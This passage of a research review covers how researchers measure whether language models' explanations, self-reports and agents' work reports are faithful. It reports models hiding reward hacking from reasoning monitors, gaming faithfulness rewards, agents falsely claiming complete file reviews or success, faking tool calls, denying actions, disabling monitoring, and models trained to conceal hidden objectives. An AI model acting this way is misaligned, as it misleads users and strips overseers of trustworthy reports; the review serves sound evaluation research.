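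The choice of denominator can also hide failures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a score based on the number of edits that changed the answer but went unmentioned, divided by the total number of edits. In the example, 30 of the 200 edits are failures of this kind, so the model scores 85% even though it leaves out three-quarters of the edits that changed its answer. If edits rarely change the answer, nearly every model scores close to 100%. The paper therefore also reports the share of answer-changing edits that the model mentions, which is 25% here.

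Phi-CCT has its own weakness, because it depends on how many of the auditor's edits happen to matter. Siegel and colleagues derive the relationship. Let t be the share of influential edits that the model mentions, f the share of other edits that it mentions, and k the number of influential edits divided by the number of others. Then:

Phi-CCT = √k × (t − f) / √[(t × k + f) × ((1 − t) × k + (1 − f))]

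In the example, t is 0.25, f is 0.10 and k is 40/160. If the model behaved the same way but half the edits were influential, its score would rise slightly to 0.20. If only 1.4% were influential, as in the common-sense set, its score would drop to 0.06. Two auditors who chose different edits could therefore publish very different scores for the same model.

When influential edits are rare, the measure also favours short explanations. If the auditor asked the model from the example to be more thorough, it might mention 32 of the 40 influential edits but also 96 of the other 160. Phi-CCT would then fall from 0.18 to 0.17, even though users would learn about 80% of the real causes instead of 25%. The change would be an improvement only for users who would rather read about several false causes than miss a real one.

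To allow for this trade-off, Siegel and colleagues proposed a second score, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, plot t against f for each, and measure the area under the curve. A model whose mentions carry no information gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The short and thorough explanations in the example together give about 0.64. This score does not depend on how common influential edits are.

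Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC. In tests with hints, Young found no such pattern across models, possibly because the tasks were so different. Siegel and colleagues note that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. A leaked answer key is an embarrassing reason, and training a model to please users may encourage it to give another one. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary questions could overestimate how faithful a model would be when people are likely to disapprove of the real cause.

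### Training a model on the test

If a score measures how well a model's explanations match what influenced its answers, developers can reward a model for improving that score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They used inserted words and what they called user-bias hints, such as a statement that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

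Phi-CCT is calculated over a whole set of edits, so it cannot be used to reward a single explanation. The researchers instead gave each explanation a reward of 1 if influence and mention agreed and 0 if they did not. Unlike the correlation, this reward can favor a model that never mentions any edit. In the 200-edit example, influence and mention agree in 10 + 144 cases, for an average reward of 0.77. A model that never mentioned an edit would average 0.80, because most edits have no influence. The researchers therefore built training sets in which half the edits changed the answer, so that such a model would average only 0.5.

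They first tried a more direct approach, fine-tuning the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an edit had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between the models' answers and the words' real influence rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their decisions, the fine-tuned models still failed to mention the words that had influenced them.

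Rewarding the explanations themselves worked better. Phi-CCT on inserted words rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For the user-bias hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, with up to 0.691 on question types not seen in training. It gives the same three figures for the yes-or-no training, which seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

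Part of the gain may also be an artefact. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential edits before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. An edit that changed the answer at the start might no longer do so by the end. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, and they did not measure how far.

### Passing without becoming more open

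Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward: copying large parts of the prompt into the explanation, and saying less to avoid mentioning the wrong thing. They found no significant increase in copying, but the explanations did get shorter, especially when they did not mention the edit.

The reward depended on a single inserted phrase, so a model lost no reward by leaving out other parts of the question that its answer relied on. A model could therefore become more likely to mention the planted cause while its explanations became less complete overall. Shorter explanations might be an improvement if the models cut only irrelevant details. The researchers note that short explanations may omit context that people need for oversight, but they did not ask people to rate the explanations.

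The user-bias hints allow another shortcut. When the model writes its explanation, it can see both the teacher's suggestion and its own answer, so it could mention the teacher whenever the two match. Suppose that 100 of 200 hints change the model's answer to the suggested one, 20 suggest the answer it would have given anyway, and it rejects the other 80. Under this rule, the model would mention the teacher 120 times, including all 100 cases where the hint changed its answer, and score about 0.82. It would score higher than either trained model without any information about what had caused its answer.

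Such a model would be more open about teachers, which has some value. But its mentions would not be grounded, and the rule would not help reveal that the colour of a building had changed the answer. An auditor could detect the shortcut by using more hints that agree with the model's original answer. A model following the rule would mention these as often as the hints that changed its answer.

An inserted adverb does not point to a particular answer, so this rule cannot explain the gains on inserted words. For these words, the model might instead predict which ones would matter to most readers. "Secretly", for example, changes the meaning of a sentence about someone staying late at work to finish a colleague's report. If a different model could predict the influential words equally well from the text alone, the trained model would not need special knowledge of itself to succeed.

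The models mostly learned to disclose the kind of influence that the researchers had rewarded them for disclosing. Training on user-bias hints did not transfer to inserted words in either model, and training on inserted words did not transfer to user-bias hints in Qwen. Llama, however, scored 0.18 on user-bias hints after training only on inserted words, which suggests that it may have learned something more general than a habit of mentioning adverbs.

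A model could also exploit the use of software to search for the inserted word, because an explanation that says "secretly" made no difference would still count as a mention. Siegel and colleagues had also warned that a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to produce a list of words instead of an explanation. More seriously, they thought that a model also rewarded for pleasing people might disclose its reasons faithfully except when people would disapprove of them.

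### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that pushed a model towards concealment. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, but a model could also avoid it by reward hacking without writing about it.

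The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

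If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the two changes together are worse than either alone. Every 100 shortcuts at the beginning would have become about 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs. The affected run was also small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

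Google's penalty discouraged the model from writing about a shortcut, whether or not it had taken one. Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded a mention if the cause was real and silence if it was not, so the model never gained by hiding an influence. Their reward requires the auditor to know which causes were real. For a planted word, the auditor can find out by removing it. For a shortcut that nobody has anticipated, the auditor may have no label on which to base a reward, and a general instruction to produce acceptable reasoning could have the same effect as Google's mistake.

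A model may not disclose its shortcuts even if training leaves its reasoning alone. Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Google's comparison run suggests that a model that already writes about its shortcuts may continue to do so if nothing discourages it, but not that models will start doing so unprompted.

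### Does the test disturb the decision?

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that these tests interfere with what they are supposed to measure. They argue that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the explanation, but that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision. They cite experiments in which asking for an explanation affected accuracy, and others in which adding "Please answer this question" reduced it. Editing the prompt can also interfere, since a model may refuse to answer a question with words missing, and a prompt that another model has rewritten may contain patterns that reveal the test.

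Asking for an explanation only after the model has answered keeps the request from changing the answer. Cheah and colleagues did this in their training. They had the model decide in one conversation, then asked for the explanation in a new one that contained the prompt and the decision. This is close to ordinary use, since people usually ask a chatbot "why?" after reading its answer.

Written reasoning comes before the answer, so the two cannot be separated in this way, but a hint experiment does not need to separate them. The model writes its reasoning both with and without the hint, so any effect of writing it is present in both runs. A difference between the answers must therefore come from the hint or from chance.

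The edits are meant to change the model's decision. When adding a professor's opinion to the prompt changes an answer from C to B, the auditor checks whether the model's explanation of B mentions that opinion. The run without the hint is used only to establish what the model would have answered otherwise. Andreou and colleagues likewise caused the ads whose notices they checked, which made their ground truth more reliable.

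The objection is stronger against deletions. If an auditor removes the trip to Ghana to find out why the model originally answered "malaria", the auditor is judging an explanation of the answer to the full question with evidence from an incomplete one. The model may process the incomplete question differently, perhaps by filling in what is missing. An auditor can avoid this mismatch by adding a cause to the prompt and judging the model's explanation of its answer to that edited prompt.

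Random variation is a bigger problem in tests that insert single words than in tests that plant hints. Young set the models' temperature to zero to limit it, as did Siegel and colleagues, but a trivial change to the text can still flip an answer. Hints changed at least 20% of each model's answers to one particular wrong option, which would rarely happen so often by chance. In the common-sense set, by contrast, 1.4% of 20,000 edits changed the answer, or about 280. If adding a stray comma also changed 1% of answers, most of those 280 changes would reveal little about the effect of the inserted words' meaning. Researchers would have to test harmless edits like this to measure how often they change answers.

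Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) also argue that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the process inside the model. This is a good reason to distrust a pass, because a model can mention the professor by following a simple rule. It is a weaker reason to discount a failure, because if the professor's opinion repeatedly changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete whatever process produced it.

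## Language models trained on known preferences

A planted hint affects one answer, but researchers can also change the model itself by training it to have a certain preference, then ask what it prefers. This is the closest counterpart to buying an ad with chosen targeting, except that a model may learn a preference only partly, so researchers also have to measure what it learned.

### Naming a tendency

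Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) outline the three behaviours in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Some models learned to gamble, such as by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Others learned to write insecure code, or to play a game where they had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves.

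The models could then describe what they had learned. Lindsey reports that a model trained to gamble described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". The models could not have copied these descriptions from the training examples, which contained only the behaviour.

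Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the effect in three open models by training only a tiny addition to one layer. The models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words. Many of the questions allowed only a few answers, such as "risk" or "safety", so a high score could partly reflect what a model says by default. There is evidence against this for gambling, because when the researchers gave a model the internal change learned from insecure code and asked it about risk, only about 11% of its answers matched the gambling description.

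In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated what produces the risk result in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They found that training had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which shifted it towards a general concept. In a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the shift included "cautious" and "lowering". The shift alone was enough to produce both the choices and the self-description.

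This explains how training on choices can change how a model describes itself, but the change may not reflect self-knowledge. If the shift makes everything related to caution more likely, the model might describe a stranger as cautious too. Researchers could test this by asking the model about other people, or by training it on preferences too detailed for one general concept to capture.

### A hundred characters with random preferences

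Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, took the second approach with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models:

1. They assembled 100 characters, each of whom always made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes.
2. For each character, they drew five weights at random between -100 and +100, one per attribute. These were the target weights.
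3. They used the weights to generate 50 choices per character, and fine-tuned both models on the resulting 5,000 examples. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. They had each model make 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and estimated the weights it was using. These were the learned weights.
5. In other separate conversations, they showed the model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They told it not to reveal its choice. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers to get the reported weights.

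To generate a choice, the researchers first rescaled each attribute. If condos range from 1,000 to 2,000 square feet, a condo of 1,900 square feet scores 0.9 for size. They then multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + w3 × x3 + w4 × x4 + w5 × x5

The character chooses the option with the higher total. Suppose that Macbeth's random weights are those in the second column of this invented example:

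| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Weight × A | Condo B | Weight × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | -60 | 0.9 | -54 | 0.4 | -24 |
| Ceiling height | +20 | 0.5 | +10 | 0.3 | +6 |
| Natural light | +80 | 0.3 | +24 | 0.7 | +56 |
| Quiet | -10 | 0.6 | -6 | 0.9 | -9 |
| Walkability | +40 | 0.2 | +8 | 0.5 | +20 |
| **Total** | | | **-18** | | **+49** |

One training example shows the model two condos and Macbeth's choice, "B", but not the reason for it. The model has to infer from 50 such examples that this Macbeth likes bright, small condos and slightly prefers noise.

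Step 4 runs the calculation in reverse. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, looks for the weights that best predict the model's choices. It assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(-s))

where s is the weighted sum of the differences between A and B. The further A's total is above B's, the closer the probability gets to 1.

The researchers compared the sets of weights using correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

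| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reports and learned weights | .10 | -.01 |
| Reported and learned weights, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

### What the comparisons rule out

The first row shows that the preferences took hold. Without this check, a wrong report could simply mean that the training had failed.

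The second row shows that the models could report their weights, but far from perfectly. A correlation of .54 means the learned weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reports.

The third row rules out informed guessing as an explanation for the trained models' scores. Because the weights were random, common sense was already a poor guide to them. But the training was imperfect, and some of a model's original, more conventional preferences might have survived in its choices. The model could then have scored well by reporting what most people want. The original models, without this training, answered the same questions, and their reports had almost nothing in common with the learned weights.

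The researchers also used separate conversations so that the models couldn't read their own earlier choices and work out the weights from them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of most claims in this field, but in *Can LLMs Introspect?* they call this the field's most carefully controlled positive result. They also note that an outsider can estimate the same weights by watching the model choose, as Plunkett and colleagues did. An auditor who can collect 50 choices has little need for the model's report, so reports would be more useful where choices are rare or dangerous to collect.

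For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves, so the models could not succeed by memorizing the answers. They used the target weights as the correct answers instead of the learned ones, because common sense might have caused the differences between the two. Training on the learned weights could then have taught the models to adjust their reports towards common sense.

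The improvement still has more than one possible explanation. The examples may have taught the models to draw on information they had not been using. The examples may also have taught the models that characters in this task often have odd preferences. If the earlier reports leaned towards conventional tastes, that lesson alone would have made the later ones more accurate.

The experiment tests whether reports are correct but barely tests whether they are complete. The prompt named all five attributes and required a number for each, so the models could not leave one out. Facebook's notices in 2018 failed mainly by omission. To test a model for the same fault, researchers could ask it an open question about why it chose condo B and see which attributes it mentioned.

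### Preferences nobody had implanted

Users mostly want to know about preferences that no researcher has planted. Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. They estimated the weights from 100 choices per character, then compared them with the models' reports. The correlations were .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlations to .71 and .70.

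The researchers compare the trained models' accuracy with that of people, for whom the highest correlation in similar research is about .80. But this experiment lacks the safeguard that random weights provided in the first. If a model associates Jean Valjean with a preference for cheap cereal, that association can influence both its choices and its report, and the two will agree even if the report does not draw on the process behind the choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this may explain why most of the models they tested gave better-than-chance reports before any training on preferences.

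The missing control is a prediction of GPT-4o's cereal weights by a different model with the same training in reporting.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used controls of this kind on other behaviours that nobody had implanted. The researchers ran nine behavioural tests on models from six companies. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of many academic subjects. The researchers also asked the model to predict these rates from a description of the situation. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged .04 across the tests. It was .16 when they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

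Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation for their predictions about themselves to .24, but the general question still did as well, at .28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better than either, at .35. The largest models showed no clear improvement. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour.

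The results of .04 and .46 do not necessarily contradict each other. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a model's behaviour varied across many situations, while Plunkett and colleagues asked about five named attributes of a single choice. Common sense may also predict a fictional convict's breakfast preferences better than it predicts when a chatbot will give in to pressure.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described how they behaved before the training. A model trained to give better reports should therefore have its choices measured again.

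### Choices improve before reports do

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models made by Alibaba, and tracked the results during training. They trained adapters, small additions to a model's layers, and left the original model unchanged. They again used 100 characters with random weights, and the training data contained only choices.

In the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the choices became accurate long before the reports did:

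| Point in training | Learned and target weights | Reported and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An auditor who tested only the earlier version might have concluded that the model could not report its preferences. The later figure is something of a best case, because the researchers tried 15 training configurations and picked one partly for the accuracy of the model's reports.

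Models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters also learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but none learned to report accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their learned weights, so these models tended to give high numbers to attributes that counted for little or against an option. The researchers could only speculate about why.

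The delay does not seem to be a general rule. In Gemma 4, another family of open models, only the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports, not the smaller one. The larger model's reports improved along with its choices in some training runs and never became accurate in others. In both families, then, a model could make good choices without reporting accurately.

The delay also largely disappeared when the researchers let the Qwen model write out its reasoning before reporting, though they tried this on only one training run. The model may have used the written reasoning to work through imagined choices and infer its weights from them. If so, its reports could again be explained by inference from choices, which the separate conversations were meant to rule out.

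### Parts used for both deciding and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues compared the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model to study what accurate reporting requires. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and measured how the model's choices and reports changed. In the later version, the information about preferences was stored five or six layers earlier than in the first version, out of 64 layers. The researchers suggest that preferences have to be stored early enough for other parts of the model to put them into words.

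They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer layers.

Next, they tried to identify accurate reporters without reading the reports:

1. They took the early and late versions of the 32-billion model and trained a second, smaller adapter on each, using the same choices by one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs. Both members of each pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.
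2. They estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the model's choices, and separately how much it contributed to the reports.
3. They compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover the same share of the adapter's effect, the other models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate reporters. The similarity scores are only estimates, so this test is better evidence that choices and reports relied on some of the same parts.

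The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. The researchers built every accurate reporter on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version. The difference in overlap could therefore come from something else that changed during the extra training.

Another test avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early version alone. The model tended to report more accurately on characters with greater overlap, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.38).

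### True by a separate route

An accurate report may still not depend on the preference it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, distinguish two ways in which training could produce one:

- **Grounded:** training → preference → report
- **Bypassed:** training → preference, and separately training → report

In the second case, training a model to gamble also teaches it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If its taste for risk then disappeared, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the tendency caused the report or the same training caused both. Plunkett and colleagues concede something similar about their weights.

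Ad explanations can have the same structure. A platform may send an advertiser's settings to both the software that delivers the ad and the software that writes the notice. The notice can then still cite those settings even when other factors determine who sees the ad, as with the gym in Saarbrücken.

Random weights and separate conversations only rule out guessing and reading back, so they don't answer this objection. Retraining a model to see whether its reports change doesn't settle it either. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, measured harmfulness correlated at .79 with the models'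 ratings of their own harmfulness.

Each round of training could have changed the behaviour and the self-rating separately, and in places they changed by different amounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second round of trivia training reduced average harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43, while the self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The trivia models' self-ratings also have a simpler possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer.

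Two other experiments show that separate routes are a realistic possibility. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a model to begin its answers with arbitrary words. It then got better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate those words with questions about its answers as well. But they had restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, which made the task much easier.

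The other experiment, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), altered models' internal activity directly. Changes that made a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not reliably make it take risks, and changes that affected its choices had only weak effects on how it described itself. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a single shift that affected both. Whether self-description and behaviour change together may depend on the model and on how researchers produce the change.

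Atkinson and colleagues' results are the best evidence that some reports on implanted preferences are grounded. If training stored a separate list of facts for reporting, there would be no obvious reason for reporting and choosing to share so many parts of the model. But both tasks require identifying the character, and the shared parts might do only that. The researchers also allow that some of their accurate models might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe.

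Training on accurate reports could make the problem worse, because it rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training led to causal bypassing. They had more success when they altered the internal value a model was supposed to report and trained it to report the altered value. A model that relied on some other clue to the original value would then answer wrongly. The reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

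For an auditor, the distinction between a stored fact and a grounded report matters most when conditions change. A stored fact may be accurate in the situations covered by training and wrong elsewhere, and a test that uses only familiar situations will not reveal this. Even a grounded report is useful only if the model gives it. This is a separate problem with models trained to deny a behaviour, such as some in *Introspection Adapters* by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026).

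### Is Macbeth's preference the model's own?

Plunkett and colleagues told the models to "make hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters". The prompt asking for a self-report began by asking how heavily "you" had weighted each attribute, then told the model to imagine being Macbeth or someone else. Atkinson and colleagues used nearly the same prompt but defined the task as stating the preferences the character would have. A model could therefore treat the question as being about Macbeth rather than itself.

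A person who has watched a friend choose condos can describe the friend's taste without introspection. Language models can also describe patterns they have learned about things other than themselves. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on the distances and directions between an unnamed "City 12345" and other cities. The models could then name the city. A model may be able to work out Macbeth's weights from individual choices in the same way.

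One reply is that the name does not matter, because the weights inside the model determine which condo it picks, whoever the preferences belong to. If the report comes from the same weights, it is a grounded account of the model's decision. Whether or not it does, an auditor can check it against the choices.

But the doubt does limit the result, because a model's ability to describe 100 characters is not evidence that it can describe how it behaves when it is not playing one. Betley and colleagues asked models about themselves, so their experiments are less open to this objection, but the tendencies they asked about were much simpler.

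Researchers could help test whether knowledge of a character explains the result by training one model to choose as Macbeth and another to predict what Macbeth chose, using the same 50 examples. If both models reported the weights equally well, that knowledge would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also implant random weights without any character, so that the model chose between condos when a user asked, and then ask it for its reasons.

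## Model statements checked against action logs and known training

An agent is a language model that carries out a job by opening files, running commands and using other software. Each action and its result are added to the model's input, so it can report what it did by rereading that text. This is easier than the task of a model trained to choose condos, which has no list of its weights to consult when asked about them. The agent's software usually logs the same steps, so an auditor can check the report against the log.

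The user records in the TikTok audit could contradict a claimed cause but not confirm one. An agent's report on its work is mostly about actions, so these logs can also confirm its claims or reveal an omission. If a user asks for a review of forty files and the agent opens thirty, a complete report has to mention the ten it didn't open.

### Claiming to have read every file

In 2025, the AI research organization Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it never took. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite Transluce's investigation in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* and measure how often newer agents overstate their work.

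The study gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The tasks were long but feasible, and all the files fit within the amount of text each model could handle. The prompt asked the model to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to claim success. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

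The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of unread files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed that it left files unread.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
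| Missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The models' ranking depends on whether omissions are counted along with false claims. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent about a gap, but it made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Even so, Opus told the user that files were missing more often than Grok did.

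The test was lenient because an agent could read one line of each file and claim a full review without being marked wrong. Of the runs that reached every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Most of the misses were due to unread text. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when any were missing. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77% of defects, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed checking.

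In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This produced more complete reviews, but for each model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

These rates do not apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

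### Reports from ordinary work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

Their definition covers claims that the agent's records contradicted and claims that the records did not support, so some of these claims may have been true. One agent ran a code checker, kept only a summary line giving the number of files checked, and then announced "All clean." The summary line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check did find one.

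To study what agents get wrong, the researchers collected 339 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

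A list of actions would not expose either error, because both agents did the work they described. The auditor also has to check the work's effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this using AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose databases show whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures were falsely reported as successes. The rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. On another set of tasks, the rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% where none could. Verification may have made the reports more accurate, but the settings could also have differed in other ways.

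Most of the errors are false claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work was contradicted. An admission therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, although with only 21 cases, the error rate among admissions could still be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level.

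Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of these episodes, and its share grew over time. The overall rate of episodes fell, however, so inaccurate reports may also have declined, but more slowly than other problems.

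One possible cause is training that rewards work for looking finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a file review incomplete, they still failed to say so 93.6% of the time. The training may have worked for impossible tasks but not for tasks that are merely tedious.

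### Keeping and checking the log

A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organization, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used system logs independent of the agents. Researchers placed code in the agents' workspaces that could run in place of a legitimate software module. It ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the security issue. Three of those 13 said that the code had not run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agents may not have known that it had run. In some trials, the agent also deleted or overwrote the file that the code left behind, so the finished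 workspace was not a reliable record either.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

People cannot read every log, so Yang and colleagues built a detector using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It compares each claim in a report with the records, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of that difference may come from the detector's instructions, which described more clearly what the researchers counted as unfaithful.

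### Searching for a hidden behaviour

With a log, an auditor can start from the agent's claims and check them one by one. In a blind audit, the auditor isn't told what to look for. Researchers give a model a particular behaviour or secret, train it not to admit this, and then ask auditors to identify it. As with implanted preferences, the researchers know the right answer, but here the model's statements may mislead the auditor.

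Marks and colleagues used this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

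Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used small language models as auditors instead. They trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- A model that gave hints about a secret word without saying it.
- A model that followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.
- A model that gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender.

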